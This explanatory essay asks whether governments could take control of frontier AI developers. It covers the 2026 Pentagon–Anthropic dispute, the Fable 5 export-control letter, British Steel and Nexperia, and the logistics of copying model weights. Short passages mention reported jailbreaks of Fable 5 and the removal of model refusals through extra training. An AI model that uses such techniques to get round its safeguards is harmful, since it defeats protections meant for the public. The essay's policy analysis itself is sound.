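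### Would the president obey?

Truman obeyed the Supreme Court, although his lawyer had told Judge Pine that the courts could not restrain a president. Other administrations have been less cooperative. In 1861 Lincoln's administration ignored a ruling by Chief Justice Roger Taney that the army was holding a prisoner unlawfully. In March 2025 Judge James Boasberg told the government to turn around planes carrying Venezuelan migrants to El Salvador, but they did not turn back. He later found probable cause to hold officials in contempt, though the government denied violating his order.

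Courts have few ways to force an administration to comply. They can fine or jail officials for contempt, but the marshals who enforce their orders work for the Justice Department, and the president can pardon people for criminal contempt.

A president who defied a court would still need other people's help. Truman could run the steel mills only because their managers and workers stayed. If a court ruled the seizure of an AI developer unlawful, the developer's engineers would have a legal reason to refuse to work for the government. Cloud companies would have a reason to cut off the computing power and might face lawsuits if they did not. Officials could avoid much of this resistance if they already had the model's weights on government computers and employed people who could run it.

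## What happened when the US government pressed AI companies in 2026?

The US government pressed AI companies several times in 2026, using purchasing rules, export controls and personal persuasion. The companies gave way in some cases but not in others. The government did not seize a company or demand a copy of a model's weights in any of the cases that became public.

| Episode | What officials wanted | Power they used or threatened | What the companies did | What the government got |
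|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon and Anthropic, from February | Claude for all lawful uses | Threat of the Defense Production Act, then supply-chain laws | Refused and sued | Anthropic out of defense work, with Claude's limits unchanged |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | No access for foreigners without a license | Export control letter | Switched both models off for everyone | An 18-day suspension |
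| White House accord, September | Internal controls and outside auditors | None | Six companies signed | A promise it cannot enforce |
| Nvidia, November | Jensen Huang back as chief executive | Persuasion by the president, and reported talk of the Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon denies | Rehired him | The chief executive it wanted |

### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful use" of Claude, but Anthropic would not give up its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

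In the last week of February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until Friday to agree. If it refused, it could lose the contract, or the government could force it to provide full access to Claude, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says conflict between Pentagon and Anthropic*. The threats were somewhat inconsistent, since forcing Anthropic to supply Claude implied that the military needed it, while dropping Anthropic implied that the military could manage without it.

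Anthropic refused. On February 27, the day of the deadline, Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they intended to remove the company from the federal supply chain.

The Pentagon seems to have abandoned the Defense Production Act at that point. No order under the act became public, and the Pentagon's next steps stopped the military from using Claude instead of making Anthropic supply it. This was probably because it was doubtful that the act allowed the Pentagon to demand that Anthropic drop the limits, while a defense secretary has wide discretion over what his department buys.

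### The supply-chain risk designation

A supply-chain risk designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it bars the supplier from some or all defense work. Hegseth issued one on March 3 under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. He found that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk", that national security required its removal, and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove all Anthropic products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defense work.

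The Pentagon designated Anthropic under a second law, 10 U.S.C. 3252. Anthropic challenged that designation before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco, who temporarily blocked the government in March. It challenged the designation under the 2018 act in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case, so the Pentagon could keep removing Claude.

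Lin set aside the designation under section 3252 on August 27. That law defines a supply-chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and she held that this definition did not cover a company enforcing the limits in its contract in good faith. She also concluded that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticizing it, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

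The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1 on September 25. The 2018 act is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" how the product works. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to do certain tasks.

Anthropic argued that the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" limit the law to people with bad motives. Katsas disagreed, because "manipulate" does not always imply bad intent. The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims.

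Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Formosa Deportiva, in her view a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly does not pose the kind of risk the law covers. Her reading would apply the law only to suppliers that hide something from the government, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly.

Under the majority's reading, the Pentagon could argue that almost any leading developer manipulates its product, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. The Pentagon would still have to find that excluding the company was necessary and that no milder measure would work, but judges often defer to such findings. A developer that wants military customers now has a reason to train its models to refuse less, even if nobody orders it to.

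The two rulings are compatible because they interpret different statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. The Pentagon needs only one valid legal basis to exclude Anthropic, so the company remained excluded even though it won one of its cases. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

The exclusion was narrower than the February announcement suggested. ETV Bharat notes that the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the federal government as a whole. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using Mythos by early June. If that is right, the department was using one Anthropic model while it removed others.

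The Pentagon therefore never got what it first asked for. It made an example of Anthropic and gained a favorable precedent, but lost a model it had been using on classified networks. In October, Undersecretary of Defense Emil Michael ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

### What other developers agreed to

Hours after Trump's announcement in February, OpenAI said it had reached an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified network. Anthropic's refusal was therefore less of a problem for the military than it would have been if no other company had a comparable model. A developer has less power to block a government's use of AI when the government can buy from a competitor.

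In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to new models. Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI* reports that the companies would supply versions with reduced or disabled safeguards so the center could look for dangerous capabilities. Government testers could then run models unavailable to the public, but only to evaluate them.

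Engadget's writer thinks most companies sign agreements like these to avoid being treated as Anthropic was. That may be partly true, but OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the center's predecessor in 2024, when no such threat existed. Developers can also have their own reasons to want expert testers.

The government has also tried to write the terms it wanted from Anthropic into its standard contracts. Mondaq's *License To Model* describes proposed terms that would let agencies use any AI tool they buy in any way the law permits. The terms were still a proposal in the summer. If they took effect, a developer could keep its limits on use by not selling to the government.

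### Why Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, and switched it off that Friday because of a government order, although the order did not require it to cut off Americans. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic needed a license to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Mondaq reports that it had 90 minutes to comply.

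The letter relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Both uses were new. National Law Review calls the letter the first known use of export controls against a specific frontier model on national security grounds.

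Officials feared that users could jailbreak Fable 5, or get around its safeguards, and use its full hacking abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* traces the letter to a phone call in which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told the administration that his company had found jailbreaks for the model.

Anthropic thought the danger was slight. It had seen a demonstration of the technique, which found a few minor, already known flaws. The company said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It added that it had tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others, and that nobody had found a universal method of defeating them.

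A senior Trump administration official said that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns had led to the export controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). On that account, the order was partly a response to how Anthropic had dealt with officials. Outsiders could not judge how serious the flaw was because the letter gave no specifics.

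Anthropic was suing the government over the supply-chain designations at the time, so it is natural to suspect retaliation. The reported call from Amazon is some evidence against that. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so it had little to gain from an invented problem.

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, along with "certain trusted partners" and their foreign staff. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a set of US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable. For a few days, officials were in effect choosing who could use one of the most capable models in the world.

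The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after two weeks of negotiation. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that the settlement covered only those two models, so the government could take the same action against any developer's next model.

Another developer held back a release without a public order. Also on June 26, it said that at the government's request it was offering its new models first to a small group of partners, and that it had told the government which partners were taking part. It called this a short-term step and expected to release the models more widely within weeks. Mondaq describes the government's review of new models as "voluntary", but backed by the threat of export controls. Anthropic had just lost its best product for two weeks, which gave the other developer a good reason to agree, though it might have agreed anyway.

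The government was also offering help. About a week before the letter to Anthropic, the president directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies in a memorandum to partner with willing AI companies to secure their best models, including by helping to vet staff. According to Homeland Security News Wire, officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models, but the industry objected and the June executive order left the idea out. A developer deciding whether to accept that help in June 2026 could therefore see that the same government might cut off some of its staff's access to its models overnight.

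### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee among the accord's terms. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit (2026), but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

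Anthropic signed the accord four days after it lost in the D.C. Circuit. Its dispute with the Pentagon was about particular uses of Claude, not oversight in general. The accord also required less than the Pentagon had demanded of Anthropic, since companies did not have to change how customers could use their models.

Gizmodo (2026) reported that in early October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a Super Intelligence Force. Congress did not create the force and has given it no powers. But its members run agencies that do have legal powers, and they can coordinate how they use them. Emil Michael, for example, the force's vice chair, is also a senior Pentagon official.

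The Pentagon's Emil Michael made the clearest threat of the year in an interview published in October. He vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that refuse to cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. Stan quotes his justification that "you can't give models the control over humans".

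The June letter at least responded to a reported flaw in one model, but Michael's threat was about how companies behave. "Cooperate" could mean anything from sharing test results to dropping limits on military use. A threat this vague may affect more decisions than a specific one, because developers have to guess what will annoy officials.

It might also help a developer in court. Lin relied on evidence of the government's motives when she ruled against the Pentagon. A company that received an export control letter after a political dispute could similarly quote Michael to argue that the government was punishing it. But the argument might not succeed, because the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion despite the officials' public attacks on the company.

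### Nvidia and its chief executive

Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train frontier models. Its co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November after admitting he had been unfaithful to his wife. Reports connected him with a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, but Beijing denies that she did. On November 17 Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, said the directors did not intend to bring Huang back. Five days later they voted unanimously to reinstate him, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*.

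Trump told CNBC that he had spoken to Nvidia's directors "directly and indirectly" and had "convinced them". He did not confirm Semafor's report that he had dialed into a board meeting. Mollman reports in *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* that the White House communications director said Trump was "totally involved". CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* reports that administration officials spent the weekend before the announcement planning Huang's return and offered the company assurances.

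The *Washington Post* then reported that Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, had discussed using the Defense Production Act as leverage over Nvidia's board. The act does not let a president choose a company's executives. But an administration official told the *Washington Post* that the act could force Nvidia to shift production to less profitable military projects, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*.

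A Pentagon official denied the story, saying that the conversations "never happened" and that neither Hegseth, Feinberg nor Michael, whom the *Post* also placed in the discussions, had made such a proposal, according to Cook (2026), in *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*. The official was anonymous, as were the three people familiar with the matter whom the *Post* cited, so readers have little basis for deciding between the two accounts.

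Even if the report is accurate, it does not show that the threat worked. According to Free Press Journal's *Pete Hegseth, Pentagon Officials Discussed Using Wartime Law To Pressure Nvidia Board*, Trump and Vice President JD Vance may never have heard of the idea, and someone who knew the directors' views said the directors did not feel threatened by the talks. Bill Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told the *Post* that the law would not support tying Nvidia up in government contracts. He thought export controls would be more effective.

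The directors had other reasons to change their minds. Nvidia's shares rose by more than 30 percent on the day it announced Huang's return. The administration had also told the board that Huang was not a security risk, which removed one obvious objection to him.

The *Wall Street Journal*'s editorial board suggested another reason, that Trump had assured the directors his administration would not punish Nvidia over possible export-control or securities violations if it took Huang back. If so, he offered the company leniency rather than threatening it. The difference may matter little to a company whose foreign sales depend on government licenses, because the president could also refuse to make such a promise.

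Senators from both parties asked which officials had advised the board and what they had said. Nvidia had disclosed only that it received "input from senior levels of the United States government". Informal pressure leaves courts little to review, so in this case Congress may be the only body that can find out what happened. Huang is due to testify before the Senate Banking Committee in December.

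Influence over who runs a company is hard to place on the ladder of control. If a president helped an AI developer's chief executive get his job back, the executive might later be more willing to delay a release or give an agency early access, and the president would not need a separate legal power for each request.

### Could the companies refuse?

In February 2026, Anthropic refused a demand that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had backed with a threat, and it kept its limits even after he carried out part of the threat. In June, it complied with a formal export-control order within hours. The penalties help explain the difference. Defying Hegseth risked a contract and some future business, while executives can go to prison for willfully violating export controls. Anthropic could also comply with the order without giving up a principle or handing over anything it could not get back.

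Without a formal order, the government had more success when it asked for little. Companies agreed to early testing, a staged release and an unenforceable accord. Nvidia's decision was bigger, but its shareholders plainly liked it, so it is weak evidence that pressure alone can change what a company does.

Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon. It lost a $200 million contract, and defense contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. But less than two months after the D.C. Circuit ruled against it, the company went public, valued at well over $1 trillion. A smaller developer that depended on defense contracts might not have survived the same treatment, or might have given in before the deadline.

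The government learned about new models through voluntary agreements and blocked two releases with an order. It also briefly decided who could use Mythos 5. It failed to set the terms on which Anthropic supplied Claude, and it isn't known to have directed what any developer trained or to have taken a developer's weights against its wishes.

That record supports the argument that the government would be able to block a release anyway. It is much less informative about whether the government would gain control of the weights, because officials did not publicly ask for them. Officials also never faced an emergency in which they believed they needed a particular model within days. All of these episodes involved the same administration, and a different president might be more cautious or might use the full set of powers at once.

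Public cases probably also make companies look more defiant than they are. Anthropic's refusal made the news and led to two lawsuits, but a developer that quietly changes a contract or delays a model after a federal official calls has no reason to announce it.

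## What do recent government takeovers of companies in Britain and the Netherlands show?

US officials blocked AI models and pressured Nvidia's board in 2026, but they did not take over any company's operations. In 2025 the British and Dutch governments went further, Britain with a steelmaker and the Netherlands with the chipmaker Nexperia. Both companies had Chinese owners, and each government feared losing production that its economy relied on. The British government kept the steelworks running and now owns it. The Dutch government stopped Nexperia from moving production out of Europe, but the company's head office lost control of its operations in China.

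### Nexperia and a law from 1952

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. Its factories in Germany and Britain make silicon wafers, and its plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines cut the wafers into chips, package them and test them, according to *Bedrijfslevenbeleid* (2025), a letter from the Dutch economy ministry to parliament. Wingtech, a Chinese company, has held a majority stake since 2019.

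On September 18, 2025, the ministry first heard that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving money, technology and know-how to a foreign company he controlled. It also heard of plans to close or sharply shrink the European sites. Vincent Karremans, the economy minister, intervened on September 30, according to the timeline he gave parliament (Karremans (2025), in *Beantwoording verzoek over tijdslijn*).

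Karremans used the Goods Availability Act of 1952, which no minister had used before (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The act lets a minister order whoever holds certain goods to maintain them, or not to alter, move or use them up without permission. Karremans's order let him block decisions that could harm Nexperia's production capacity, know-how or survival. The Ministerie van Economische Zaken limited the order to one year. Every factory was to continue ordinary production and exports.

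The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* reports that the Dutch government said it had "effectively seized control" of the company. Karremans rejected that description, telling parliament that the state was acting as a supervisor and had not taken the company over.

A court removed the chief executive. On October 1 several of Nexperia's directors asked the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal to investigate how Zhang was running the company. The court suspended him the next day. After a hearing the following week, it appointed a director with a casting vote and put all but one of the company's shares under an administrator. Wingtech remained the owner but could no longer use its shares to run Nexperia.

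Karremans maintained that the court case was legally separate from his order, but the case helped him. Karremans (2025) explained in *Beantwoording vragen over de situatie omtrent de ingreep bij Nexperia* that the board's cooperation was very important because the order worked through the head office's control of its subsidiaries. The state joined the case and supported the directors, partly because the court might suspend the man most likely to resist.

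### How Nexperia lost its Chinese operations

On October 4, China began requiring a license for every export of Nexperia's products from the country. The minister, Karremans, stressed in a published exchange with two members of parliament that the requirement was not a ban (Kouwenhouven, Saris and Karremans, 2025, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*). But the licenses came slowly, and Honda had to stop making some cars.

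That month the Chinese units also stopped following instructions from the head office in Nijmegen. The head office accused them of refusing to pay for wafers and opening unauthorized bank accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026). The Chinese units complained that the head office had interrupted their wafer supply.

Karremans suspended his order on November 19 because China seemed to be granting export licenses and he thought a suspension would help the talks. Nexperia still had to tell him if it moved equipment or know-how between its sites. In December he said the cabinet was keeping the order in reserve.

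Suspending the order did not reunite the company. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a formal investigation and kept Zhang suspended. In May, Wingtech filed a claim for 8 billion yuan (about $1.19 billion) against Nexperia, related companies and three executives. In August a court in Dongguan froze Nexperia's stakes in its Chinese subsidiaries until 2029. Nexperia says it has no control over those subsidiaries, which have been arranging for Chinese suppliers to provide wafers.

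The dispute was still going on in November 2026. The Enterprise Chamber imposed new restrictions on Wingtech and told it to withdraw some of its claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million if it refused. Wingtech says that it will appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026), a report in Chinese state media.

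Karremans claimed that his order could secure assets outside the European Union. It may have done so in Malaysia and the Philippines, where production continued, but Nexperia's Chinese units could ignore its headquarters in Nijmegen because they controlled the plant and had the support of local courts. Conversely, Wingtech's auditor could not verify 57 percent of the company's assets, mostly because they belong to Nexperia companies that Wingtech cannot access.

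### British Steel and a law passed in a day

British Steel's plant at Scunthorpe has the last two blast furnaces in Britain that can make steel from iron ore. Its Chinese owner, Jingye, planned to close them. Restarting a cold blast furnace is difficult and expensive, so the government had little time to act.

On Friday, April 11, 2025, ministers announced that they would recall Parliament. By the end of Saturday, both houses had passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act and it was in force, according to American Legal Blogger's *UK passes emergency legislation to authorize public interest directions* (2025). The Constitution Society's *Anything but Ironclad* notes that Parliament passed the bill unamended and criticizes how much discretion the law gave ministers.

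The UK's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* lets a minister direct a steelmaker to keep using equipment in England that is at risk of falling out of use. The minister can tell the company to hire people, appoint officers, make payments or manage the plant in a particular way. If the company disobeys, or the minister thinks it might, the government can do anything the company could do to keep the equipment in safe use. Officials may enter by force, stop the owner from selling the equipment and require anyone on the site to help. Anyone who refuses without a reasonable excuse can be imprisoned for up to two years.

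Newspapers reported that workers turned Jingye executives away from the plant on the morning of the vote. The government then took over operations, and the existing workforce kept the furnaces going. Jingye still owned the company because the act gave ministers no power to take its shares. Running the plant cost the government about £1.3 million a day, according to a National Audit Office figure in Eastern Eye's *Why the UK has taken British Steel back into public ownership* (2026).

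The government spent the next year trying to agree on a sale. In May 2026 it gave up and announced a second law (UK government's *New legislation gives Government power to bring British Steel into public ownership*). It took British Steel into public ownership on July 16, 2026, the day after that law received royal assent (LBC's *British Steel taken into public ownership to 'protect the UK's national interest'*). An independent assessor will decide how much compensation Jingye should get, and the government has indicated that the amount could be zero.

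### Why Britain kept its plant and Nexperia did not

The Netherlands already had a law it could apply to a chipmaker, although the law's drafters had expected to amend or replace it soon, according to the 1952 papers of the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. Britain passed a new law for one industry. Both governments acted quickly. Karremans issued his order 12 days after the first reports, and the British government had its powers a day after announcing the bill.

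The British case gives some support to the claim that a government could take control of frontier AI anyway. The lack of an existing law covering a company gives it little protection if ministers have a majority in Parliament, because they can pass a new one quickly. A US president could not count on getting a law passed as fast, given the Senate's rules.

The results probably differed mainly because the British government could take possession of the plant. Everything it needed was at Scunthorpe, where its own officials and police could enforce the law. Nexperia's factories were in several countries. The Dutch government contacted Germany and Britain early to arrange supervision of the sites there, but the Chinese government opposed the order.

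Neither case shows whether a government can run a company whose staff oppose it. Scunthorpe's workers would have lost their jobs if the furnaces had closed, and Nexperia's directors went to court against their own chief executive. The nearest thing to a test was at Nexperia's Chinese units, where the head office could not make staff obey.

Staff who help a government can also risk being sued. Wingtech's lawsuit alleges that the three executives helped enforce discriminatory Dutch measures. The British act protects people from being sued for following its directions, but it cannot stop a foreign court from hearing a claim.

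### What carries over to an AI developer

An American developer may run its models in data centers in several countries. If the US government took over the developer's head office, it would have to control the foreign data centers through that office, as Karremans did. A foreign government could tell the local operator to ignore instructions from the head office, and then the US government would have the same problem as Nexperia.

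If an AI developer's head office holds the encryption keys, it may be able to remotely lock a foreign data center's copy of a model, unless someone there has already made an unprotected copy. Nexperia lacked this advantage over its Chinese plant, where its main leverage was to stop sending wafers.

A breakaway AI site could also be more independent than Nexperia's Chinese units, which had to find new suppliers of wafers. A site with a working copy of the weights, the software to run them and enough chips could keep using that model without the head office. It would not get newer models, and its chips would eventually wear out.

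Copying also makes timing much more important. Moving a chip factory takes months, so Karremans could still prevent most of the move when he acted 12 days after the first warning. A developer or thief could copy a model's weights in far less time, and an order not to move them would be too late once they had been copied.

The British government wanted steel, so it had to keep a whole steelworks running, but a government that wanted an AI model could take just a copy and let the company keep operating.

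Both interventions, like most of the US seizures before 1952, were meant to keep a company doing roughly what it already did, so they provide little evidence about whether a government could make a developer train a different model.

### What could British and Dutch law reach?

The British steel law does not cover AI. Britain's general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, lets the government make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the country, or when war or terrorism threatens serious damage to its security. The government must need the regulations urgently, and existing law must be inadequate.

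The regulations can do almost anything an act of Parliament can, including requisitioning property with or without compensation. If hackers were using a stolen model to shut down British hospitals, ministers could probably take over an American developer's servers in a British data center. They might also order its London staff to hand over files or switch off a service. But the regulations must be a proportionate way to deal with the emergency, so ministers could not use them just because they wanted a better model.

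Emergency regulations lapse seven days after ministers put them before Parliament unless both houses approve them. Even if approved, they expire after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones. They cannot ban strikes, and breaking them carries a maximum of three months in prison. No government used these powers in the act's first 20 years. During the coronavirus pandemic, as with British Steel, ministers asked Parliament for a separate law instead.

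The Dutch act requires less of an emergency. A minister can issue an order whenever he thinks it necessary to keep goods available "in preparation for emergencies", according to the current wording quoted in a question to the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament. He can send the order to anyone who holds or uses the goods, so a Dutch data-center operator could receive one even if the American developer refused to cooperate.

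Servers clearly count as goods under the current act, but a file of model weights might not. The act uses the Dutch civil code's definition, which covers physical objects and property rights. The original text, in Staatsblad's *Wet van 10 Juli 1952 ter verzekering van het beschikbaar blijven* (1952), by contrast, covered intangible things.

If weights count, the act would best support an order not to delete, change or move them. An order to give the ministry a copy would be harder to justify, because the act is meant to keep goods available and does not mention transferring them to the state.

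If someone refused to obey an order, the 1952 text also allowed officials to force their way in and the minister to have the work done with the offender's own equipment. The offender's staff had to help, a duty that the main US seizure laws do not impose. Anyone who lost money because of an order could claim compensation.

A European office without servers would give either government much less to seize. Its staff might be able to log in to machines in the United States, but the developer could cancel their accounts from California within minutes.

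## What does physical custody add to legal authority?

A developer in California can lock its London staff out of a model within minutes because it controls the machines and the keys. A government would need the same control to use the model without the developer's consent. It would also need several other things, some of which it could obtain by legal order much more reliably than others.

### What it takes to run a frontier model

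Running a model requires its weights, the keys to any encrypted files, computing power, and serving software, the code that spreads the model across many chips and passes users' requests to it. Improving the model also requires data and skilled staff.

| What the government needs | Would a legal order alone deliver it? | What refusal, delay or resignation would do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Only if a court accepts that a law covers them and someone at the company sends the file | The government has no model |
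| Serving software | The same | The agency has to adapt publicly available software, which could take weeks |
| Keys and passwords | Only if the people who hold them comply | The agency has a file it cannot read |
| Computing power | Usually, and the government can also buy it or use its own | Little effect on running a few copies, but a long delay in training a new model |
| Data | Perhaps the stored data, but not what future users would have provided | The current model still works, but the next one is worse |
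| Skilled staff | No | Faults take longer to fix, and the model falls behind its rivals |

If the government only wants to run a model, it would have little trouble finding the computing power. A model with one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), stored at one byte each, takes up about 1 terabyte. The main chips in Venado, a supercomputer at a US nuclear weapons laboratory, each have roughly 100 gigabytes of fast memory, so one or two dozen could run a model of that size. Venado has 2,560 of them, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). That would be plenty for an intelligence agency, but not for serving millions of customers or training a new frontier model.

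A developer that encrypts its model weights and keeps the key could hand over the whole file without giving the government anything useful. A judge can fine or jail people who defy an order to produce the key, but that takes time.

### How much does the government need the engineers?

The government cannot rely on an order to secure skilled staff, because it cannot make engineers stay in their jobs. Allard's 2026 essay *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* is the most detailed insider's account of what would follow. He writes that he spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier developer, and on a personal site under the same account name he describes himself as a software engineer at OpenAI.

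Allard assumes that a determined government will find a legal way to get what it wants, and he asks what it would lose by doing so. In his invented scenario, the government forces a developer to retrain a model without its refusals. Employees keep working, but they stop staying late and start writing memos to protect themselves, so the job takes twice as long as usual. Three or four important researchers leave within a month. Managers reorganize their teams, investors worry that the government will take the company's technology, and customers gradually leave, so the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

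Allard gives several reasons why a developer is so fragile. Much of what a developer knows is in its researchers' heads, because nobody has a reliable recipe for a better model. California doesn't enforce noncompete agreements, and many top researchers are already rich enough to quit. Meta offered researchers pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars but still had not caught up with the leading developers when he wrote.

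The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood reached a similar conclusion about government-run AI before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024), he calls the workforce the biggest hurdle and rejects the idea that the government could hire leading experts just by "cutting a bigger check".

Both men are engineers writing about the importance of engineers, and neither had seen a government try this in an emergency. A commenter on *Soft Nationalization*, an essay about how the US government might control AI developers, thinks that people who argue against a full takeover treat AI as a normal technology, and that the feasibility of a takeover depends mainly on how worried the government is. Some researchers might also stay through a takeover if they thought the country was in danger, much as steelworkers and railroad workers stayed when the government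 ran their companies.

Allard's argument is also mostly about staying at the frontier. Running a finished model for a few months takes far fewer people than building the next one, and most of the people running it do not need to be famous researchers.

He may also overestimate how much the government would need the developer for retraining. People have often removed refusals from openly published models with a modest amount of extra training. An agency that held the weights of a closed model could try the same. It would need skilled engineers, and the retrained model might be less capable, but it would not need the developer's help. Without the weights, it would have to persuade a court that the Defense Production Act covers retraining.

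Allard himself expects the staff's leverage to shrink, because developers are trying to automate as much of their research as they can. He argues that a company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, but one in which 15 executives oversee mostly automated research is more like an ordinary defense contractor. The government can replace executives or threaten them with personal liability. If he is right, possession of the weights and machines will matter more over time, because the government will need fewer people to use them.

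### A demand for the weights without custody

Suppose the president wants an intelligence agency to have its own copy of a developer's newest model, and the developer objects. Every copy is in a data center that the developer owns or rents. The demand would go through roughly these steps:

1. Government lawyers look for a law that covers weights. They may advise that there isn't one, and the official who has to sign the order may refuse.
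2. The company receives the order and can reject it. In an emergency it may have only hours to decide.
3. The company asks a judge to block the order while it sues. The judge can do that within hours.
4. The company goes public, unless secrecy rules prevent it. Congress can hold hearings, deny the agency money or change the law.
5. If the company loses or gives in, employees with the right access have to decrypt the file and send it. They can refuse or resign. If the weights are on rented machines, the cloud company's staff may be able to refuse as well.
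6. The agency's own staff or contractors set the model up, and they can also refuse.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives some idea of how long such a dispute can take, although officials wanted new contract terms, not the weights. Hegseth made his demand on February 24, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), and the D.C. Circuit ruled 213 days later. Anthropic kept its model throughout and had seven months to argue its case in court and in public.

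Officials could skip some of these steps by sending armed agents to a data center without warning. They would still need the keys and would have trouble keeping a raid on a large data center secret.

### The same demand with custody

Now suppose the developer has put the same model in a government-owned data center as part of a security partnership. Officials control access to it, but the contract allows them only to guard and test it.

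1. A senior official tells the site's manager to copy the model to the intelligence agency's machines. The manager can refuse, but the official may be able to replace her.
2. The agency's lawyers can object that the contract forbids it. The official can overrule them, or find a lawyer who disagrees.
3. A technician copies the file. He can refuse too, but a colleague could do the same job in an afternoon.
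4. The company may find out from a log, a leak or a worried employee. It can then sue, go public and refuse to deliver its next model.
5. An inspector general or a congressional committee can investigate if somebody alerts them.

Only the manager, the lawyers and the technician can prevent the copying, and they all work for the government or one of its contractors. The company, the courts and Congress can object only after the agency has the model.

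Suing is also less useful once an agency has the model. A company that sues the government for breach of contract usually has to go to the Court of Federal Claims, which mostly awards money. Unless another court orders the agency to stop, it can keep using the model and pay later.

Objections from people inside the government could still matter a great deal. A manager who asks for the instruction in writing, or a lawyer who threatens to resign, may be enough to make an official reconsider. But the developer has no say in who those people are, and a government that plans to misuse a model can choose people who are unlikely to object.

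### Thirteen minutes and 55 days

A connection that carries 10 gigabits per second would take a little over 13 minutes to send a 1-terabyte file. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman 55 days after he ordered the steel seizure, which is enough time for the same connection to send the file nearly 6,000 times.

These figures are illustrative, since developers rarely publish the size of their best models and connections seldom run at full speed. At half speed, the copy would take about 27 minutes. A model ten times as large would take a little over two hours at full speed. Even a judge who acted on the day of the seizure could easily be too late to prevent the copying.

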